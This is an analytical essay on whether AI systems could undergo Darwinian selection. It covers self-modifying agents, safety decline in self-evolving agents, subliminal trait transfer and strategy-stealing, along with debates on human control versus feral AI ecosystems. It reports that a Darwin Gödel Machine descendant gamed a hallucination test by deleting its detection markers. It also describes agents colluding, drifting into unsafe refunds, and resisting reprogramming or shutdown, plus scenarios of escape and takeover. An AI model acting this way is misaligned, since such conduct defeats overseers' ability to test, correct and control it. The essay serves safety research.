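None of this changed the weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a hash of the weights would have matched after every step. The improvements were in the surrounding code, and they also worked with a different model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent's code on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent's code on that model.

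The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore shows selection among lineages of deliberately altered agents. The agents evolved better ways of writing code, but this does not show a change in their goals, and Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behavior. People chose the benchmark, and the agents could not change the rule for picking parents. Later systems loosen some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure for self-modification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive each clade (an agent and all its descendants) is. An agent with a poor score can therefore still gain from having good descendants.

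### Safety lost in a single lineage

Most studies of "self-evolving" agents follow a single agent through a series of changes. Its behavior may end up far from where it started. Researchers often call this drift, but it usually isn't the random drift of population genetics, and it isn't selection either, because the agent has no rivals.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that became less safe as they improved themselves. It covers changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps an agent follows).

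Absolute Zero changes a model's weights by having the model set itself coding tasks and train on its own attempts. Every model tested gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after this training. The decline was gradual over a run of 200 steps, and it occurred even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

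Changes to memory had a larger effect. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, worked through programming tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies it found useful. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and produced harmful code for 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%. Its weights did not change. New instances given the same strategies would presumably be less safe too.

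A single event can be enough to make an agent unsafe. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, another agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Its safety collapsed at round 60. In a related test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. In over 60% of cases, leading models then chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed users or the business. They never did so without the memories. The test shows how strongly such memories can influence a model, but not how often agents would write them.

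In the experiment on tools, each agent had two similar tasks, so that it could write a program for the first and reuse it for the second. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a decline, because many of the programs (24% to 48%, depending on the model) were insecure from the start. But saving a program also preserves its flaws, and a checksum would not detect them, because the program has not changed since it was saved.

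These experiments had no competing lineages, but the one on workflow involved selection. Software tried new workflows for 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the one that did best on ordinary coding problems. The agent's refusals of harmful requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow produced three answers and chose among them. It tended to favor the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one when a request was harmful. Safety seems to have been a correlated trait, like accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market. Without a neutral condition, though, it is hard to say whether selection favored the less safe workflows or whether most workflows with several steps would have been less safe anyway.

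### Rewards and imitation

Agents can also change because of results that accumulate in their prompts. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) let a small model solve mathematics problems either directly or with a coding tool. The model lost 0.2 units for solving a problem directly and 0.7 for using the tool. A correct answer earned it 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On hard problems, using the tool therefore increased the model's expected score if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

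Han and colleagues trained versions of the model to use the tool. They then gave each version up to five easy problems and put the results in its prompt before testing it on hard ones. One version used the tool on 57.3% of the hard problems after no easy ones but on only 17.2% after five, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The model without this training also used the tool less, but its accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%.

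The model's weights did not change here either, and no versions competed, so this is drift in one lineage. The goal may not have changed. The model may have been trying to earn as much as possible all along and drawn the wrong lesson from easy problems.

In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough of them colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. Everyone could see what the others had chosen and earned. Training against collusion worked at first. When four colluders were enough, it cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7% in the best case. But over three rounds, collusion increased again if two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged collusion.

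No agent in this group died or reproduced, so there was no selection among agents. The result looks more Darwinian if collusion counts as the replicator, since more agents adopted a successful strategy. Even then, the agents might have worked out the advantage for themselves instead of copying others.

*Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, separately scores two ways of abandoning a goal. In a simulated stock market, an agent's goal favors some stocks and a competing goal favors others. The agent drifts through action if it buys the wrong stocks or saves money it should invest, and through inaction if it completes a temporary goal and then fails to sell the stocks it bought for that purpose. A developer who looks only for wrong actions would miss drift through inaction. Both scores describe one agent's choices, so they measure drift and not selection.

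*Interactive Alignment* (2026) addresses selection more directly. Its AI agents grow hops and barley in a simulated economy and must trade them to make beer. The question is whether a population of well-behaved agents can resist invasion by rare mutants, and one possible defense is agents that punish misconduct. Resisting invasion is different from keeping each agent stable, because a population might stay aligned even if some members drift, provided those members don't multiply.

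### Traits passed on through training data

One model can influence another without sharing its weights, prompt or memory. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" through training data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on these numbers. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes answered "cat". The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a smaller Qwen model.

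A checksum would confirm only that the numbers had arrived unchanged, and a person reading them wouldn't notice the trait, because it is in their statistics. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that the teacher's bias slightly shifts which numbers the teacher produces. If the student began with the same initial weights, it has internal structures that link the same bias to the same shift, so learning the numbers also gives it the bias. Without shared initial weights, the bias normally doesn't transfer. A system's successors would often share its initial weights, because developers usually build new versions from existing weights.

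It is less clear how easily someone could remove the trait from the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the effect. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports an effect that was harder to remove in Pythia models, which are small and openly available. The researchers replaced every number with a random draw from the distribution of the teacher's first numbers. This destroyed the sequences and preserved only how common each number was, but 40% to 92% of the effect remained.

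The inheritance isn't always exact. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may become more likely to show a related trait instead of the teacher's. That change would belong to the second term of the Price equation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, developers could avoid much of the problem by training students differently.

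These experiments are evidence of inheritance but not of selection. The researchers chose the traits, and no student model was copied more than another because of its preference for cats.

### Family trees of models

People already produce deliberate variants of AI models on a large scale. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models. It used the descriptions on the site to arrange models in family trees, each linking a base model to the models that people derived from it.

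The trees show descent with modification, and people chose almost every modification. Counting offspring in the trees is the first step in measuring selection. The second would be to show that models with a certain inherited feature have more offspring because of it. A model might have thousands of derivatives because it comes from a famous company or runs on cheap hardware, not because of its goals. Public trees also leave out versions that companies keep to themselves.

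### Acquired traits and borrowed parts

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve much faster than living things, partly because it can inherit acquired traits, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. A new AI agent can start with everything its predecessor wrote down, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit his strong arms. AI systems could also improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

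Lo and Zhao calculated how much faster this could be in their model, where individuals inherit a probability of choosing action *a*. The environment changes so that *a* succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%. The best strategy is now to choose *a* with a probability of 0.6, because a lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time it was wrong. At first, only 1 in 10,000 individuals has this strategy. They measured how long the population took to recover 99% of the growth it was losing through poor choices.

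| Mechanism | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| Selection plus inherited learning that closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation | 22 |
| The same, with one self-made variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with the best of ten self-made variants per generation | 3.9 |

Natural selection is slow here because a rare type needs time to multiply. Meanwhile, the other systems can improve by learning. The exact numbers depend on the assumed rate of learning, and the model also assumes that learning and self-made variants always move behavior in the right direction.

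The second reason for speed is that an AI system can copy working parts from others. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to the way bacteria can pick up a complete gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated species. A model could find working code and add it to itself. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that complex adaptations must evolve slowly, because an agent that copies a whole program gets the equivalent of his genes A and B together.

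Model weights can be combined similarly. *MergeRepair* tested language models that repair faulty programs and found that researchers can merge adapters trained for separate tasks without further training. *DarwinX* (2026), a system that selects among versions of the software around a model, merges useful parts from different lineages.

However, faster change doesn't necessarily strengthen selection, since sharing features also weakens competition between lineages, as Boudry and Friederich point out. The shared feature may then be a more important replicator than the agents that adopt it. Code that many agents adopt could spread whatever its other effects and regardless of which agents survive.

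### Screening deliberate changes

Developers can also screen deliberate changes, which is the best reply to the worry about them. A deliberate edit usually has a known author and leaves a record. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive shows which agent made which change, so a person can review a lineage or go back to an earlier version. DarwinX accepts a new version only if its losses on other tasks stay within a set limit. Such a rule could have rejected the workflow that made Shao and colleagues' agent less safe, if refusing harmful requests had been one of the tasks. With suitable tests, deliberate changes could even make a lineage safer over time.

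Simple screening has had mixed results. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time, but this rose to 69% when it was prompted to check for safety first. Telling the agent with harmful memories to treat them only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, well short of the original 99.4%.

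The arithmetic supports Müller and colleagues' warning about rare catastrophic failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its most promising agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks. If a new version did something disastrous on one task in 1,000, a test of 200 tasks would miss it 82% of the time. If the rate were one in 10,000, a test would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of catching it even once. Müller and colleagues add that the problem is worse because of a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easy it is to control.

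Unlike random errors, deliberate changes can also be designed to beat the test. Ofria's programs in Avida needed many generations of mutation and selection to evade his measurements. An agent that can read its own test logs might do so in a few edits. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination, meaning agents' false claims to have used a tool. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant earned a perfect score without fixing the underlying problem, by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

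Suppose the test in Lo and Zhao's model has the wrong target. Agents leave the most copies when they choose *a* with probability 0.6, but the test rewards them for approaching 0.5. With one self-made variant per generation, agents get close to 0.5 in about six generations, and with more variants they get there sooner. Natural selection still favors the rare individuals who stay at 0.6, but their advantage is only about 2% per generation. Starting from 1 in 10,000, they would need roughly 450 generations to make up half the population. Selection favors whatever leaves the most copies, so it would not necessarily correct a test in the direction that people want.

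The agents also must not be able to tamper with the screen. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-modifying system one part that it cannot edit, which can evaluate the rest and stop it. A hash would reveal any change to this part, and any change would be a reason to shut the system down. An agent might also resist changes to its own goals, but a developer who relied on that would have to trust the agent doing the editing.

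## Would selection favour some goals over others?

AI systems could inherit different goals, whether the differences arose by accident or through deliberate edits. Selection acts on those goals only through behaviour, since a goal that never affects what a system does can't affect how many copies the system leaves.

Suppose one AI agent wants to prove theorems and another wants to fund hospitals. Both need computing power first, so both earn money, rent computers and start more copies of themselves. If they are equally good at this, their goals do not covary with fitness, and selection does not change the proportion of theorem-provers.

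Capable agents might behave alike even if their final goals differ, because staying in operation, gathering resources and becoming more intelligent help with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. In a forum post about the goals of AI, Freestone traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who drew on work by Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. If both ideas are right, a population could contain very capable agents that have different goals and all spread equally well.

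This applies best to agents that plan ahead. A simpler system acts on its tendencies directly, so a difference in tendencies immediately affects what it does and the resources it uses. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, prompts that called for careful work made agents write more and go bankrupt sooner.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied similar reasoning to a contest between people and an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals people don't share. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that gains about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that its owners can decide later how to use it.

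The name comes from a game theory argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that was certain to win. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Symmetry also gives a rough idea of how influence would end up divided. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of people control 1% each. If every group can do whatever the AI does, each should expect about 1% of the long-run influence, so people would have about 99% in total. The same reasoning applies to a hundred AI lineages with different goals.

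Space colonization is an extreme case. Suppose one civilization wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives, and its neighbor wants only to expand. The first can launch the same self-copying probes as the second, with an added instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. Every probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a library of technology, so the instruction adds almost nothing to its mass.

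If the instruction slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be about four light-days behind after ten billion light-years. Ordinary accidents would matter far more. The delay would become decisive only over much longer distances. After a trillion trillion light-years, the gap would be a trillion light-years, and the faster probes would have surrounded the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the probes can't compete over such distances.

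### The cost of wanting something else

The case against strategy-stealing begins with the fact that valuing something usually means using resources on it. People spend money on music, holidays and caring for the sick. An AI lineage with comparable interests would have less left over for copying itself than a lineage that cared only about copying, and the difference would compound.

Suppose two lineages start out the same size. One puts everything into copying and doubles each generation. The other spends 1% of its resources on what it values at every doubling, so it grows by a factor of only 1.98. After *n* doublings, it is 0.99ⁿ times the size of its rival, which is 37% after 100 doublings and 0.004% after 1,000. If it postpones all its spending until the end, the two lineages stay the same size until then.

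| Resources spent each generation | Size relative to rival after 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| Nothing until the end | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a goal makes a system less successful at copying itself, the harm to its lineage depends roughly on the size of that disadvantage multiplied by the number of generations, so a small disadvantage is harmless only if the competition is short.

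Growth alone could not produce 1,000 doublings, because even a lineage that began as small as Yudkowsky's nanodevices would run out of matter after about 230. By then, the lineage that spent 1% at each doubling would still be a tenth as large as its rival, far from extinct. Its relative size could fall much further only if new copies kept replacing old ones, as AI instances could on a fixed number of computers. If instances were replaced every hour and passed on their goals, 1,000 generations would take about six weeks.

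Some writers conclude that no goal except survival can last. In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Anthony Berglas imagines several superintelligent AIs that make paper clips. A random error removes this goal from one of them, which then aims only to exist. Because it uses no resources on paper clips, it gradually displaces the others. Berglas compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the pencil may stand for a while but won't return to its point once it has fallen.

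The example assumes that an AI without its original goal would still try to exist. If it had protected itself only to make paper clips, the error would also have removed its reason for protecting itself. Berglas rejects that possibility because he thinks existence was the real goal all along. The example also assumes that the other AIs make paper clips throughout the competition. If they waited until they had no rivals, their only overhead would be storing the instruction to begin.

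Freestone likewise argues that self-perpetuation is the one lasting goal, and that other goals persist only as far as they help with it. The reason given is that anything that fails to perpetuate itself disappears, which Freestone admits is tautological. We can infer from this which systems will last, but not what goals they will have. An AI that keeps itself running so that it can prove theorems will last as long as one that values running for its own sake, if both are equally good at staying in operation.

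### The edge of a colonization wave

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a case in which competition leaves colonists no spare resources. Colonists settle a star system, or "oasis", build up resources there and launch seeds towards other systems. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony acts on its own values, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. He also assumes that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

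Let *x* be the distance that a seed travels and *T* the time from one colony to the next. If a colony launches *N* seeds, and only one in *A* survives the journey, it founds N/A new colonies on average. Selection at the leading edge then favors whatever strategy achieves

the largest x/T for which N/A ≥ 1

Suppose colonies at the front launch 1,000 seeds each and one in 500 survives, so each colony founds two more. Some colonies could then launch earlier with fewer seeds, or send them on faster and more dangerous flights, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This would continue until each colony at the front founded only one other, despite launching many seeds. A colony that spent part of its resources on anything other than expansion would fall behind or die out.

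The number of generations also matters. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which colonists travel short distances and evolution has many generations to act, with long-range colonization, which needs few generations and limited resources. A civilization's original goals would be more likely to survive long-range colonization, because selection would have fewer generations in which to replace them.

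Hanson's result also applies only to the front of colonization, and he notes that most of the colonized universe should eventually lie far behind it. A lineage that cared about something besides expansion could start using its resources for that purpose once they were too far back to help the front. However, Hanson expects colonists behind the front to hurry to catch up, with very few staying where they are. That follows if selection has already changed what colonists want, but a lineage would have to keep its original values to carry out the delayed plan.

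### What waiting requires

Postponing all spending works only for an agent whose goals can wait. An AI can put off proving theorems, but if it wants to keep particular people alive, it has to feed and protect them now. Preventing suffering is also urgent for anyone who cares about the suffering itself. In the token market, an agent couldn't correct its wrong answers later.

The savings also have to be safe. If rivals can seize stored resources, a lineage may have to spend everything on weapons and defense and never have anything left for other purposes. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a conflict between star systems. On shared computers, the safety of an agent's savings depends on the people or programs that control the machines.

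A lineage that plans to grow first and spend later must also decide when to switch. Suppose it plans to switch after 100 doublings but does so after 90 by mistake. A rival that continues for the last ten will be 1,024 times as large. Since switching too early would leave it so far behind, a cautious lineage would keep postponing, and might do so forever if the competition has no known end. The number of reachable galaxies limits how long colonization can continue, but competition among AI agents for computing power has no obvious equivalent limit.

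Selection also does nothing to preserve a goal while a system postpones pursuing it. Without error correction, the goal could decay, as the questions and answers did in one of Hintze's lineages.

### Where strategy-stealing fails

Christiano meant strategy-stealing as an assumption for the sake of argument, and he listed ways it could fail. A commenter sorted these in *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*. In several of these cases, some goals make it easier to gain influence than others do. People can more easily build an AI or institution to pursue a goal if they can check its progress. An AI that maximizes sales gets clear results every day, while one that tries to make people wiser might take years to produce a result, and that result might be doubtful.

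Simple goals also make it easier for groups to coordinate, and some values may be easier to argue for than others. Another difficulty is that people may need to survive and keep thinking to find out what they want to do with their resources. An AI whose goals are already clear doesn't have to keep anyone alive for that purpose.

Some of these differences give only a one-time advantage. Christiano thinks AI systems might gain such an advantage if they care more about the long term than people do. Suppose people and an AI start with equal resources, and people spend half of theirs at the start while the AI spends nothing. People's share falls from one half to one third, then stays there if both grow at the same rate afterwards. By contrast, a lineage that spends 1% of its resources in every generation keeps losing share to one that spends nothing.

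Wei Dai replied in the comments that even a single loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano agreed that people might misuse the new opportunities AI gives them, for example by handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

The symmetry argument also requires that one side's gain be the other's loss. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a small game in which this isn't true. A gets 3 points for winning, 2 if B wins and none if both lose. B gets 3 for winning and nothing otherwise. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button that has a 60% chance of making A win and a 40% chance of destroying both players. If A passes, B gets the same choices, but B's button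 has a 60% chance of making B win. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If A passed, B would press the button, because pressing gives B an expected 1.8 points (60% of 3) and passing gives only 1.5. A would then expect 1.2 points, which is 60% of the 2 points it gets if B wins. Pressing the button first would give A an expected 1.8 points, but surrendering gives it a certain 2. So A surrenders, even though it has the first move and the same button. A loses because it finds B's victory acceptable and wants to avoid destruction, whereas B has nothing to lose. If such confrontations were common, selection would favor goals like B's.

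### Which goals would gain

If values do continually hinder an AI's spread, selection would most clearly favour the goal of spreading for its own sake. An agent with this goal never uses its resources for anything else, and it doesn't have to remember a plan to do something else later. Selection would favour goals without a natural limit almost as much. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible always has a reason to acquire another computer, while one that wants to prove a hundred can stop once it has done so.

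Patience would help too. Hanson finds that colonists in a steady wave have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. Restraints would be a handicap wherever breaking them brings an advantage. An agent that won't lie or steal has fewer strategies to choose from than one that will, and an agent that spends time reflecting on its aims may fall behind its competitors. Agents might also gain an advantage by not minding if their successors want something else, since they can save the resources needed to preserve their goals, though then no particular goal benefits for long.

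How much selection matters depends on whether the competitors can agree to limit it. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the winning mix of "personalities" depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Living things coordinate only locally, as genes do within a body and animals do within a tribe, and otherwise mostly compete.

If one lineage wants resources to prove theorems and another wants them to make paper clips, both lose by using up those resources in a race, so both gain from a reliable agreement to slow down. But a lineage that wants expansion for its own sake has no reason to join. The others would have to stop anyone from creating such agents, or at least keep them from becoming powerful. A single worldwide authority might manage this, but it would need to control who builds and copies AI systems for a very long time. An authority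 with that much control could become tyrannical or stop useful change.

### Spreading without doing harm

A goal can help a system spread without harming anyone. Berglas notes that apple trees get people to look after them by producing juicy apples. Similarly, an AI may spread because it is useful, and while people can turn it off, hurting them usually won't help it spread.

Freestone describes a similar partnership between the Hawaiian bobtail squid and the glowing bacteria that live inside it. The squid feeds the bacteria sugar, and the bacteria's light matches the night sky, so predators below can't see the squid's outline. Both spread because of the arrangement, though neither intends to help the other.

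Some astronomers have argued that selection would favour peaceful civilizations. According to passages that Hanson quotes, Michael Papagiannis expected in 1984 that only civilizations that gave up continuous material growth would survive. Sagan and Newman thought that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves before they could colonize much of the galaxy. Hanson regards such theories as intuition, and in his own model selection favours fast expansion. The two sides disagree about whether lineages are eliminated by war, which restraint helps them avoid, or by arriving second, which restraint makes more likely.

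Spreading becomes dangerous to people when an AI wants land, energy or computers that they need and can take these without losing anything it depends on. Freestone thinks a far superior AI would be in that position, because people would have nothing to offer it, and concludes that it would kill them. That is possible, but the danger would come from the AI's power and independence, so an AI with a goal that selection had not shaped could be just as dangerous.

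People would not necessarily be safe just because AI systems depended on them. Freestone points out that predators sometimes overrun their prey and that a parasite can become virulent enough to wipe out both its host and itself. An AI lineage could likewise kill the people who ran its power plants and shut down soon afterwards. An agent that planned ahead would probably avoid this mistake, but selection alone might not prevent it, because selection favours whatever leaves the most copies now.

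## Who would do the selecting, people or the environment?

Selection favors whatever leaves the most copies, and so far people have decided which AI systems are copied most. Companies choose which models to develop further, customers choose which to pay for, and both abandon the ones they dislike. Everyone in the PNAS exchange of 2026 agrees that it would be dangerous for AI systems to evolve without such choices. They disagree about how much safety the choices provide and how soon AI systems might escape them.

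### Competition among companies and armies

The dispute began in 2023, when AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection could become a dominant force in AI development. According to Boudry and Friederich, he applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection by arguing that there are many AI systems, that they differ in fitness, and that some of their features are more likely than others to be kept and copied.

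Hendrycks expects competition to weaken people's control over which AI systems are selected. If one company hands more decisions to AI and becomes faster and cheaper, its rivals have to follow or lose business, and armies face similar pressure. He imagines a firm whose AI has produced successful advertisements for a year. The firm stops checking them, lets the AI plan whole campaigns, and may eventually give it a bank account and the power to hire people. By then nobody looks closely at how the AI gets its results.

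Hendrycks also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, meaning behavior that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, even without any bad intention. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A lion that cared for all cubs equally would leave fewer of its own. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who are likely to return the favor, but he doubts that either mechanism would make advanced AI systems help people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and adds that consulting people would only slow such systems down, so they would have no more reason to cooperate with us than we have to cooperate with gorillas.

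Hendrycks's most concrete example compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that breaks it whenever the profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $100,000 and the fine is $5 million. If the authorities catch one offender in 100, the expected fine is $50,000, so the second agent takes the shortcut and gains $50,000 on average, which puts its owner ahead of competitors. If they catch three in 100, the expected fine is $150,000, and the second agent obeys the law too. It loses its advantage, but it remains in the population and would benefit again if enforcement weakened. People can thus change what selection favors without inspecting any AI system, but they have to keep enforcement strong.

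Hendrycks also thinks AI systems could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime, because they could change their own code up to thousands of times an hour. At 1,000 changes an hour, 70 years would allow about 600 million changes. But a change counts as a generation of selection only once the new version does better or worse than its rivals. If a company needs a month to find out which version its customers prefer, 70 years allow only 840 rounds of selection. Selection might be much faster among agents that compete directly for computing power.

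### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks infers too much from Lewontin's minimal conditions. They use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the ways in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Empires are a marginal case because they can grow at their neighbors' expense without clearly reproducing. A popular AI model is similar in some ways, since it spreads by running on more machines rather than by having offspring that differ from it.

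They give the most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. Mutations in bacteria occur whether or not they are useful, whereas an engineer who changes an AI model has some idea what the change will do. The engineer can also redesign large parts at once and reject a version for reasons unrelated to how well it would spread.

They compare this to domestication. Dogs compete to breed, and breeders exclude most of them, but this hasn't made dogs more aggressive towards people, because breeders usually prefer gentle ones. The comparison also weakens Hendrycks's argument about altruism. Kinship and returned favors explain how helpfulness can evolve when nobody chooses who reproduces. If people choose, and they copy the AI systems that treat them well, those systems leave the most copies.

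Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* makes the same case for a general audience, and names designers, programmers, consumers and regulators as the selectors. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that nothing in the current selection of AI would create a desire to dominate. It describes the opposite problem, that chatbots have become sycophantic, agreeing with whatever their users believe. Some users have become paranoid or psychotic, or have killed themselves, after a chatbot encouraged their thinking.

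Sycophancy in AI systems is good evidence that people aren't selecting for domineering ones. But it also shows that people can select for a harmful trait without wanting the harm, because they enjoy being agreed with.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether a ruthless market could select for selfishness in AI, which they compare with nuclear energy and aviation. They conclude that even fierce competition among companies isn't blind selection and need not have the same results. Airlines compete hard on price, for example, but they can't attract passengers with planes that crash. The comparison works best for failures that customers can see. A crash is public, and investigators look for the cause. An AI adviser that slightly exaggerated its own usefulness in every report might never cause an accident that led to an investigation.

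Boudry and Friederich's reassurance does not extend to superintelligent AI systems that compete and reproduce without human supervision. They expect that selection would favor the systems best at staying alive and eliminating rivals, and that these systems would resist anyone who tried to reprogram them or switch them off.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In their April 2026 PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made almost the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, which people control, and "ecosystem" scenarios, which they don't. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry treats these as equivalent to domestication and going feral.

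Genetic algorithms are a form of breeding, and so are the newer methods that repeatedly vary and select prompts or whole models. Tierra was a sealed ecosystem. Ray decided when programs died, but he didn't choose which ones should succeed. The PNAS paper counts the Darwin Gödel Machine among techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, while Boudry considers it breeding because people chose its benchmarks.

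Boudry seems right about that system, but an ecosystem could develop gradually, without anyone releasing an AI into the wild at any single step. People might first let a program apply their selection criteria, then let it write new criteria, and later stop checking which versions it copies.

The paper's subtitle refers to a "new major transition". Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith used the term for changes such as the shift from single cells to multicellular bodies, in which the cells stopped reproducing independently. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry fears another transition in which evolvable AI replaces people or at least dominates them.

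Qubit's *Szathmáry Eörs* (2026), written in Hungarian, reports a press statement in which the authors warn that AI could depart from its developers' goals before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry and Friederich agree that the debate pays too much attention to that threshold. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics without being intelligent.

The authors' main recommendation is that AI reproduction remain under centralized human control, which "needs to be absolute and complete", in the HUN-REN Centre's words. That would be hard to achieve because some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can make copies without asking. Complete control would mean ending such releases and recalling the copies people already have. Forbidding AI systems to copy themselves is a much smaller demand, and Boudry supports it.

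### How breeding could fail

According to the PNAS paper, domestication may not be a safe model for AI, because breeders have mostly selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect control. Breeding a cow to give more milk, for example, doesn't make it better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive capacity, which the paper describes as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

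Boudry replies that chess computers are no harder to control, even though programmers have made them stronger for decades and they now easily beat the best human players. He argues that greater intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, which would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The paper is about the ability to escape control, though, and Boudry's reply is mostly about the motive. Chess programs have gained neither, because they can only choose moves. An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at finding flaws in the software that confines it, whether or not it wants to escape. A careless user's instruction or a badly specified task might then be enough to make it escape. Boudry's estimate of how long a motive would take to evolve is also uncertain. He writes of thousands of generations in this essay and "millions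 of rounds of selection" in a later one, without deriving either number.

Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. Suppose people rate 1,000 versions of an AI system, and each rating is the sum of the version's real usefulness and its skill at seeming useful, which vary equally and independently. If people copy the top 10%, those versions will on average be about 1.24 standard deviations above the mean in both qualities. If people could measure usefulness directly and select on that instead, the top 10% would on average be about 1.76 standard deviations above the mean in usefulness and no better than the rest at seeming useful. The problem shrinks when there is an objective test, such as whether a program runs, and grows when the only measure is somebody's opinion.

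### Many breeders with different aims

Control is also divided among many people. The PNAS paper argues that when anyone can modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads, and the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer might select for obedience, a platform might later select for the ability to hold people's attention, and a criminal might select for skill in attacking computers.

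Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices with nobody in charge, often without thinking about breeding at all. He adds that breeders who want different things pull lineages in different directions, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish.

Having many breeders helps only with traits on which they disagree. Companies may use AI for very different purposes and still all prefer systems that customers find hard to give up. Software also spreads more easily than dogs do. A dangerous dog mostly threatens the people near it, but if one user in a million breeds a dangerous AI agent and publishes it, the other 999,999 may have to deal with it.

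Boudry accepts that bad breeders can do harm. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and he blames their pursuit of profit instead of calling cigarettes selfish. The PNAS paper suggests that plants may have controlled the people who bred them. It points out that people bred sugar beet for more sucrose and cannabis for more THC, and asks "who was controlling whom". Boudry thinks this is like claiming that poodle genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy.

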